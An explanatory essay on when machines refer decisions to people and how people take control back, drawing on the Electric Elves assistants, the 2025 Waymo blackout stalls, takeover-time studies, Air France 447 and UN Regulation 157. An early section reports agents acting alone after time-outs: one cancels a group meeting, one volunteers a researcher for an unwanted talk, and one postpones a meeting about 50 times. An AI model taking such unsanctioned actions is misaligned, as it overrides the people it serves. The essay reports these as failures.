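When a machine refers a decision, the person may be in a meeting, asleep or busy with earlier referrals. The machine has to do something in the meantime, even if that means doing nothing. Referral thresholds are based on how well the person and the machine would each decide, and sometimes also on the queue, but they don't specify what the machine should do if no answer comes.

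### The Electric Elves

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe ran into this problem with the Electric Elves, software assistants that helped their research group at the University of Southern California with everyday tasks (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2002). Each member had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its hardest judgment was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, while Friday had little more than a rough idea of where the user was, but an assistant that asked all the time would have been a nuisance.

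The first version of Friday learned two sets of rules from its users' past choices. One predicted what the user would do, and the other predicted whether the user would want to make the decision personally. If Friday asked the user, it waited for an answer, however long that took. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because the missing person's agent was still waiting for a reply and had sent them no message.

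The researchers then added a time-out. If the user hadn't answered within five minutes, Friday decided alone. This worked better at first, but it led to new failures once the system ran around the clock. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time-out forced it to choose. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give.

Two more failures came from the learned rules. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division after generalising too far from its training examples. Another agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. It was applying its rule correctly, and each delay was minor, but the rule didn't account for earlier delays.

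Five minutes was also the wrong limit for many requests. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks, but an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If response times follow an exponential distribution, as the researchers assume, 63% of answers from people at their desks arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those from handheld devices do. So when a user was out of the office, Friday would usually wait five minutes and then make the decision without them.

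### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time-out with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence in which the machine can ask a person, take the decision back and arrange more time, until someone decides. They write H for asking the human, A for letting the agent decide and D for a change that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. The rule that failed was H(5)A, in which the agent asks, waits five minutes and then decides alone. With HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting, keeps waiting for the user's answer and decides alone only if none comes.

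To compare such sequences, the model uses four elements:

- EQ(t), the expected quality of a decision that a given person or machine makes at time t, which includes the harm from possible mistakes.
- P(t), the probability density of an answer at time t.
- W(t), the cost of having waited until t. It grows up to a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm.
- The cost of buying time, and the amount of time it buys.

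Without any purchase of time, the expected utility of a strategy is

EU = ∫ P(t) [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt.

For each moment at which a decision might come, the formula takes the quality of that decision, subtracts the cost of the wait and weights the result by its probability. If the machine asks a person until time T and then decides alone, this becomes

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [EQ_person(t) − W(t)] dt + (1 − F(T)) [EQ_machine(T) − W(T)],

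where F(T) is the probability that the person answers by T. Buying time subtracts a fixed cost and sets back the clock that determines W. Ten minutes after the original start, a meeting that Friday has postponed by 15 minutes still has five minutes to go, so nobody is waiting in the room.

### A worked example

Suppose a decision by the person is worth 10, a decision by the machine is worth 4, and no decision is worth 0. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5, up to 30 minutes. With probability 0.7 the person is present, and their response time is exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes. Otherwise they never answer.

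If the machine decides at once, the result is 4.0. If it waits for as long as the person takes, it gets 10 minus an average waiting penalty of 2.5 when the person is present, and loses 15 when the person is absent. The average is 0.7 × 7.5 − 0.3 × 15, or about 0.75.

If the machine asks a person and waits up to six minutes before deciding itself, the person answers in time with probability 0.7 × (1 − e^(−6/5)), or 49%. The decision is worth 0.49 × 10 + 0.51 × 4 = 6.9 on average. Subtracting 2.1 for the average wait of 4.2 minutes leaves 4.8.

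The machine could also postpone the meeting. Suppose a 15-minute delay causes annoyance that subtracts 1 from the result, and waiting during those minutes subtracts nothing more. If the machine asks throughout and decides alone at the end if no one has answered, it gets an answer 67% of the time and the result is 7.0.

The table adds the results for a person who is present only 10% of the time:

| Strategy | Person present 70% of the time | Person present 10% of the time |
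|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 0.75 | −12.7 |
| Ask for six minutes, then decide | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Postpone by 15 minutes, ask, then decide | 7.0 | 3.6 |

Six minutes is almost exactly the best limit in the first column, because the longer nobody answers, the less likely it is that anyone is there. After six minutes without an answer, the probability that the person is present has fallen from 70% to 41%, and the chance of an answer in the next minute is about 7.5%. An answer would add 6, the difference between the two decisions, so waiting another minute gains about 0.45 on average and loses slightly more than that.

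Scerri and colleagues show that a machine should sometimes keep waiting for a silent person rather than take the decision back. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, a machine that was right to ask should wait indefinitely. This would apply to a person who is certainly present and answers at random moments. In the example, the chance of an answer falls with each silent minute, so the machine should give up after six minutes.

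In the second column, the machine shouldn't ask. Unless it can gain time with little loss, asking is worthwhile only if the person is more than about 42% likely to be present. A six-minute limit would be a good choice when people are usually available, but if their availability then dropped to 10%, a machine with that limit would do much worse than one that never asked.

### The assistants after the change

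The researchers rebuilt Friday around this calculation. It used a Markov decision process, a standard method of planning under uncertainty, to choose its next step based on the user's location, the time and the state of the meeting. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the four earlier failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

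The model's estimates show why one rule couldn't work for every meeting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then deciding was worth 41.9, deciding at once was worth 14.8, and waiting indefinitely was worth −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking and then deciding was worth 14.6, the same as deciding at once.

A further experiment varied how harmful it was to keep colleagues waiting. As that harm increased, Friday first asked its user more often and then less often. When waiting did little harm, Friday decided alone because a wrong guess also did little harm. When waiting was very harmful, it again decided alone because it couldn't risk a slow reply, even though its decision might be poor. High stakes are therefore not enough reason to ask a person if the harm comes from delay.

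The planning method wasn't always necessary either. Friday also ran auctions to choose the next speaker at the research meeting, and those followed much the same pattern every time. Three lines of code, which asked, waited and then decided, closed the auctions at nearly the same time as the full planner.

Users could also set fixed limits on the planner. Some barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others from acting alone in certain situations. These limits hold even if the planner's estimates are wrong, as long as the software recognises the situation correctly.

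The evidence for the new version has some weaknesses. The users came from the researchers' own group, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. Users also adapted to the software, with some coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The calculation treated each decision separately, and Scerri and colleagues admit that if agents hand many decisions to one user, the user is less likely to answer any of them promptly.

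### The San Francisco power cut

That problem appeared on a much larger scale on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes all over the city.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. On one day, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests spiked and the backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion. The company then paused its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

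Later reports show how much harm the delays did. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in data it submitted to the state regulator. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) puts the number at nearly 1,600, each lasting at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the actual number may be lower because the same car could stop more than once.

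People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff also had trouble reaching a person who could take over. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

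### When every machine asks at once

About 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars shortly after the power cut, or about 36 per worker. That many workers can be plenty if cars rarely need help and need it at different times.

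Suppose each answer takes one minute, so 70 workers can give 70 answers a minute. If 35 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises this to 105, the queue grows by 35 a minute. After ten minutes, 350 requests are waiting and a new one has to wait five minutes. The real queue can grow faster, because a car waiting in a junction blocks others, which may then need help too.

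In the worked example, this is like moving from the first column to the second. A designer can measure how often and how quickly people answer on ordinary days, when one car's need for help has little to do with another's. In a power cut, many cars ask for help at once for the same reason, so each is much less likely to get a prompt answer. Waiting also becomes more harmful, since traffic is already heavy and fire engines are on the road. Under such conditions, the calculation favours acting alone or pulling over to allow more time for an answer.

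The calculation favours acting alone only if the car's own decision is good enough. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could often cope, but Waymo hasn't said how many of those followed a remote confirmation. The figure therefore doesn't show that the cars that stopped could have gone on safely without confirmation.

### Disagreement about the cause

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in the Cyprus Mail article that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures.

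The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected all of the remote workers' suggestions. He also suspects that companies in the industry handle excess requests badly. For instance, if several cars block one another, someone may have to free one particular car before the others can move, and a system that treats every car separately may send help to the wrong one.

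Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would have been safer. He thought the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that the mistake was a regulation requiring one.

Each explanation calls for a different fix. More remote workers would shorten a queue, but they can't help a car that has no connection. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, while Waymo's account implies that many requests did arrive. Both could be true in different parts of the city. Riggs's point supports a fallback that works without a connection. Cummings's demand for more capacity is compatible with that, since a car that has pulled over may still need a person to get it moving again.

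Waymo could settle much of this by publishing a timeline of the requests and answers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a regulator's conference in January, the company acknowledged only a "small number" of obstructed emergency vehicles. According to SFCTA, it declined at a city hearing in March to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

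### One answer for many requests

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It told the hearing it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. A Waymo director quoted by Wang said the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, after which cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact a remote worker.

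This last change removes requests from the queue instead of answering them faster. Many of the cars probably sent much the same request, and one person can answer it for all of them. Scerri and colleagues suggested something similar for their assistants. If one agent is likely to postpone a meeting, another can wait for that decision before interrupting its own user.

The benefits office could do the same. Suppose 300 claims raise the question of whether a live-in carer counts as a resident. If the assessor refers each claim separately, caseworkers will spend 60 hours on them, at twelve minutes each, and may reach different answers. If it groups the claims, someone with the authority to interpret the rule can settle the question once. But a mistake in that answer would affect all 300 claims, just as a wrong message about a power cut would reach every car.

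A common answer also has to fit the event, and later disruptions had other causes. On 4 July 2026, robotaxis got stuck in traffic lanes during San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked important streets, according to a letter from the mayor quoted by KQED. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. In November, flooded streets stalled several more robotaxis, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). It is unclear from these reports whether the cars were waiting for remote workers, but instructions about dark traffic lights would not have been enough in either case.

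The fleet has meanwhile grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. It also reports that the city now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events. This reduces how many cars could need help there at once, but it works only for events the city knows about in advance.

### When a fallback is safe

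Stopping is a common fallback because it seems neutral. It nearly is on an empty side street, but stopping in front of a fire station could lead to deaths. The driving-automation standard SAE J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stopped state that a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue. Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for what qualifies as a minimal risk condition.

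He also thinks a car's behaviour while it waits for help should affect its official level of automation. A car that continues safely or reaches a minimal risk condition by itself would belong at level 4, which, unlike level 3, doesn't rely on a person as the fallback. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, would arguably belong at level 3.

Whether a fallback is safe depends partly on how long it lasts. A car that blocks a lane for ten seconds does little harm, but the ambulance in San Francisco lost 40 minutes. The designer should therefore judge the fallback by the longest plausible wait, not the average.

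The fallback also has to work while the fault that triggered it persists. A car that needs a remote instruction before it can pull over has no fallback for a network failure. The fallback also has to work when many machines use it at once. One robotaxi stopped at the kerb is harmless, but 200 stopped on the same street may block it.

An unpaid benefit claim can do as much harm as a stopped car, though less visibly. Suppose a claimant is due 800 a month and has to pay rent on the first. If the caseworker decides a few days late but still before the first, the delay does the claimant little harm. If the decision comes after the first, she may fall into debt or lose her home. The harm rises sharply once rent is due, so the office should base its time limit on that date, not on a fixed number of days in the queue.

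The office referred the claim because the assessor was unsure, so carrying out the assessor's provisional verdict when the limit is reached would be risky. A refusal issued this way would be like Friday cancelling the research meeting after its time-out. The office could instead make a provisional payment and keep the claim in the queue.

Suppose 100 referred claims are about to miss the rent date and 70 of them are sound. Paying all 100 would send 56,000 to people who are entitled to it and 24,000 to people who aren't. The office can try to recover the 24,000, but some of it will be gone, and repayment may be hard on people who have little money. Applicants with weak claims could also learn that they get paid when the queue is long. Whoever sets the office's policy should decide, before the queue forms, whether paying every claim is better than letting 70 people with sound claims be late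 with their rent.

### Counting on a person to step in

People sometimes take control without a request from the machine. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, work out when a machine can rely on this. In their model, trying to take over takes attention and effort from the person, measured by h, and succeeds with probability p, which they estimate from how often the person has intervened before.

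In simplified form, suppose human control would lower future costs by Δ. Trying to take over pays if pΔ is greater than h. If the machine also offers to hand over, which costs a, the takeover is certain. That extra step pays if (1 − p)Δ is greater than a. Leaving the initiative to the person is therefore best only if Δ lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), and such values exist only if

p ≥ h / (h + a).

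With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold for p is 0.6. If p is 0.7, leaving the initiative to the person is best when Δ is between 0.43 and 0.67. If p is 0.4, leaving it to the person is never best, and the machine should either keep control or offer to hand over. When p is too low, Banik and Hovakimyan recommend that designers alert the person or make it easier to take over. At the benefits office, p is close to zero for the 9,200 claims that caseworkers never see, so a person decides one of these only if the assessor refers it.

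In a test on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height, the method had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which doesn't match its own results. A simpler rule, which switched to the person whenever the drone was too far from its target state, had a cost of 55.3, higher than leaving either one in charge throughout. That rule didn't account for the cost of switching or the chance that the person wouldn't intervene.

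A program with preset values of p stood in for the person in this test, and the descent lasted three seconds. A real operator would hardly have had time to notice that something was wrong. The result supports the warning against switching based on error alone but provides no evidence about how people would perform.

### Software agents in the middle of a task

AI agents that carry out long tasks face these choices repeatedly. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that such an agent has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, while allowing for slow answers and actions already under way. They recommend extending transfer-of-control strategies to cover permissions, tools whose results are uncertain and steps that nobody can undo. Their report reviews research and makes proposals, but it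 does not test agents built this way.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and needs approval before it deletes the old one. The user is asleep and won't answer for eight hours. If customers all still use the old database, the wait does no harm. If the agent has already switched half of them to the new one, the two sets of records will differ more with every order and become harder to reconcile.

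The agent should therefore ask before it redirects any customers, even though only the deletion needs approval, because a long wait would do little harm at that point. If it has already redirected some customers, it can gain time by stopping new orders on both databases, which would lose sales, or by merging the new orders back into the old database. Either choice may be better than deleting the old records without approval or leaving the task half-finished all night.

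Several agents can also overload one user, as the cars overloaded Waymo's remote workers. If ten agents each ask three questions an hour and each answer takes two minutes, the user spends the whole hour answering, and an eleventh agent makes the queue grow. Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated requests for approval can burden people. A referral also achieves little if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to judge it.

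They propose that the software coordinating the agents keep a record of who is responsible for what and which commitments are still open. This record could also list questions waiting for an answer. If a payment service fails and stops ten agents, the software could then send the user one question and pass the answer to all ten.

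## Whether the person is able to take over

A person's prompt response helps only if she can do the task the machine hands back to her. She has to turn her attention to it and understand the situation, including what the machine has already done. She also needs the skill to handle the task and enough time to act before harm occurs.

To take over from a machine, a person needs attention, time to understand the situation, and skill. A person can lack any one of these while having the others, and each needs its own remedy. A loud alarm gets the attention of a driver who is watching a film, but it doesn't tell him what is wrong on the road ahead. A few more seconds help him work that out, but they don't restore a skill he lost years ago. At a benefits office, a referred claim waits in a queue, so attention and time are rarely the problem, but a caseworker who has decided few claims in the past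 year may still get it wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation makes takeovers harder. It is about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as many tasks as they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which usually include emergencies. By the time she takes over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. But the machine now does the routine work that would have maintained that skill.

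Bainbridge compares how experienced and inexperienced operators bring a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has only watched a machine do this for years may be inexperienced again, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy correction.

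Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people best remember what they use often. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute for acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted that the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 were mostly former manual operators. The plants depended on skills that the next generation of operators would never acquire.

Understanding the current situation also takes time. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds can act only on minimal information.

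Operators also can't stay ready just by watching closely. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

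Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most training for its operators.

Even if automation makes operators worse at taking over, it doesn't necessarily make a plant more dangerous. Suppose a plant run by hand has 20 dangerous situations a year, and its well-practised operators mishandle 2% of them, causing 0.4 accidents a year. If automation reduces the dangerous situations to one a year and the operators now mishandle 20%, accidents fall to 0.2 a year. If they mishandle half, there are 0.5 accidents a year, more than when the plant was run by hand. Bainbridge explains why operators get worse, but establishing how much worse requires measurements.

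### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether people lose this awareness when a machine decides for them. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The system then failed, and they had to continue alone.

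Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who work out a decision themselves take in more than people who watch one appear. The experiment measured a loss of understanding within a single task, not the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge also described.

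If a person keeps part of the work so that they can take over later, it matters which part they keep. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and had 30 people do it with different parts automated. While the automation worked, participants benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When it failed, those who hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. The division of work that is best in normal operation can therefore leave people poorly prepared to take over.

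### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They defined takeover time as the time from the alert or hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as steering or braking. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

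Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| A handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

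The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Differences in age had no clear effect.

Drivers who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so the first row doesn't mean that extra time makes them less able to respond. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In an emergency, drivers may steer or brake within a second or two, but some of these fast responses are dangerously abrupt.

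A mean take-over time of 2.72 seconds doesn't show that five seconds' warning is enough, because the slowest drivers have the accidents. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis can't establish a safe warning time. Studies also tend to leave out drivers who never reacted, which makes the averages look better.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, uses the term "takeover buffer" for the time available minus the time the driver takes. In one experiment it lists, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. With seven seconds available, the average driver has a buffer of 2.67 seconds. But takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for such data, about 8% of these drivers would need more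 than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten. These times cover only the period up to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake, which may come before the driver fully understands the situation.

Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over, but the study that made this limit popular found that drivers still had low situation awareness when they reached it. Liang and colleagues compare fixed-time experiments whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. They favour adjusting the time to the driver and the situation, though researchers have only begun to work out how. If the request always comes much earlier, drivers who see no danger may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

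### Air France 447

Pilots train far more than drivers, but they too can fail to take over when an automated system abruptly returns control to them. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report.

The plane was cruising at about 35,000 feet, with two copilots in the cockpit and the captain resting. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic control of engine thrust stopped soon afterwards. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

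One of the copilots said almost at once that he had the controls, and within seconds the two had noticed that they had lost the speed readings. The computers had detected that the readings disagreed, but the cockpit displayed no clear message about it. The crew had to work out the cause from its effects, at night and in turbulence, while flying by hand. They didn't apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which relies on known settings for pitch and engine thrust.

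The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the copilot kept making nose-up inputs. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and couldn't work out what was happening either. The warning stopped at very low measured speeds because the computers treated the data as invalid. It could start again when the copilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring it back. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were in a stall.

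The copilots were paying attention to the problem from the first seconds, and one of them had explicitly accepted control. They lacked understanding, and perhaps skill, because neither had trained for manual flying or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had some time, though not much. The faulty readings lasted about a minute at most, and the plane would have stayed in the air if the crew had roughly kept its previous pitch and thrust.

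The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely, but a single case can't show how often such handbacks fail. Other crews lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely. The BEA also identified causes that more practice alone would not have removed, including the unclear information in the cockpit.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires a less abrupt handback. It covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

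When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. It keeps driving in the meantime and must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Normally it can't start this until ten seconds after the transition demand, but it can start immediately if the car or the system has a severe fault.

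At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the rule normally intends for this manoeuvre, it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. In total, the car covers more than half a kilometre unless it slows down while waiting for the driver.

The car must issue the transition demand early enough to stop before an event it can predict, such as the end of the motorway. For an unexpected obstacle, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, when much less than 361 metres may be left. The rule therefore requires the system to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

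This makes the ten seconds different from the time limits in many takeover experiments, where a driver who is too slow hits an obstacle or finds that the automation has switched off. Under the regulation, if a driver needs eleven seconds, the automation is still controlling the car and slowing it down. The driver isn't necessarily safe, because a car that stops in a motorway lane is also a hazard.

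The system must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. During a transition demand, holding the steering wheel ends automated driving only if the system has also found that the driver is attentive, for instance because he is looking at the road. These checks cover attention, and the time limit gives the driver some of the time he needs, but neither establishes whether he understands the hazard or can still handle a car well.

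### What drivers say about handbacks

Most cars with automated steering on the road today require constant supervision by the driver. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American owners of such cars, twelve of whom owned Teslas, about their experience.

Some drivers found handbacks predictable. One said that her car had never returned control without a reason, such as missing sensor input. Others were anxious about them. A driver whose car stopped steering at construction sites with unclear lane markings described this as "nope, your turn". Another worried that an inattentive driver could go off a cliff on country roads, where his car sometimes handed back control at a sharp bend because it couldn't see around the corner.

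These handbacks come at the worst moment for the reason Bainbridge gave. The car drives the easy stretches and returns control when driving gets hard. Staying constantly ready to take over isn't an easy solution either. The driver who worried about country roads tried it, always a fraction of a second from grabbing the wheel, and found it exhausting.

Drivers also took over by accident. One had to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to show that he was there, but if he flinched and pulled slightly harder, the car gave him control. Another found that barely touching the brake pedal was enough. A driver who takes over this way may not be ready, and if he doesn't notice the change, nobody is steering.

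Perry and Ammari recruited mainly through social media and at charging stations, and only one owner shared the car's logs. The interviews show that drivers experience these kinds of handback, but not how often or whether the drivers remember the details correctly.

### Loss of skill among doctors

Experiments that last an hour can't measure how skills fade over months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers examined how well doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

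Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI at four Polish centres, either in the three months before the centres introduced AI or in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors, including the patients' age and sex.

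It is less certain that AI was the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Doctors with a heavier workload may examine each patient less carefully, with or without AI. Other changes between the two periods could also have contributed. A comparison with doctors at similar centres that didn't introduce AI would have helped separate these explanations.

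Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and so searched less actively when there was none. A reminder or a slower examination might correct that failure of attention, whereas a lost skill would take practice to regain. The study's title refers to deskilling, but its conclusion is more cautious and describes a negative effect on the doctors' behaviour.

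The result matters for handbacks in either case. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the second period, but they found them in about 145. After only three months, a hospital that relied on its doctors to find adenomas at their earlier rate during a software failure could have overestimated them.

### The contents of a good handback

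Suppose the AI agent moving customer records to a new database has to hand the task back at night. The message "Migration failed, please take over" would alert the engineer, but she may need an hour to find out what the agent has done. A better message would tell her that the agent has moved 40% of the customers, stopped because the two databases disagree about 312 orders, and deleted nothing. It would add that she can resume the move, reverse it, or leave both databases running until 6 a.m., when the next invoices go out.

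This message gives the current state, the reason for the handback, the options and the deadline. It also separates what she can still undo from what she can't. On Air France 447, a clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed would have given the crew the reason for the handback, though nobody can know whether it would have saved them.

The evidence on such messages is limited. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating the hazard's location didn't make drivers take over faster on average. They note that these alerts could still improve the quality of the takeover, which they didn't measure. Offering options may even do harm. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. A short list of options might still help an engineer at 2 a.m., but designers should test one before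 assuming that it does.

Early warning has much better support. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with more time take over more steadily and have fewer accidents, though beyond a certain point extra time helps little. How the alert is delivered also matters, and a visual signal alone is a poor choice for a driver who is looking elsewhere.

The machine can also transfer control gradually. A car could slow down first, then let the driver steer while it still controls the speed, and finally hand over the speed too. The person gets to know the situation while the machine still does part of the work. However, each person has to know which part is theirs at any moment, and Bainbridge warned of confusion if they don't. Gradual transfer isn't among the 18 variables that Zhang and colleagues compared across studies, so their meta-analysis provides no evidence for or against it. If stopping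 is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advises having the machine stop automatically and letting the person take over once the process has stopped.

Explicit acceptance means that the machine keeps control until the person has clearly taken it, for example by pressing two buttons at once. This would prevent the accidental takeovers that drivers described and gaps in which each side relies on the other. But requiring a deliberate action must not slow down a driver who has to brake in an emergency. A person can also accept control without understanding the situation, as the copilot of Air France 447 did when he immediately announced that he had the controls.

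Before the machine hands over control, a readiness check looks for signs that the person can take over. Experiments support at least one simple check, whether the driver is holding a phone or tablet. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible. Understanding is harder to check. Before giving the engineer control, software could ask her which customers are already on the new database, but a driver doesn't have time to answer questions.

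To maintain long-term skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should cover general strategies as well as fixed responses. In the takeover studies, drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, but it was often in the same session and sometimes involved the same hazard, so the studies don't establish how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to new situations.

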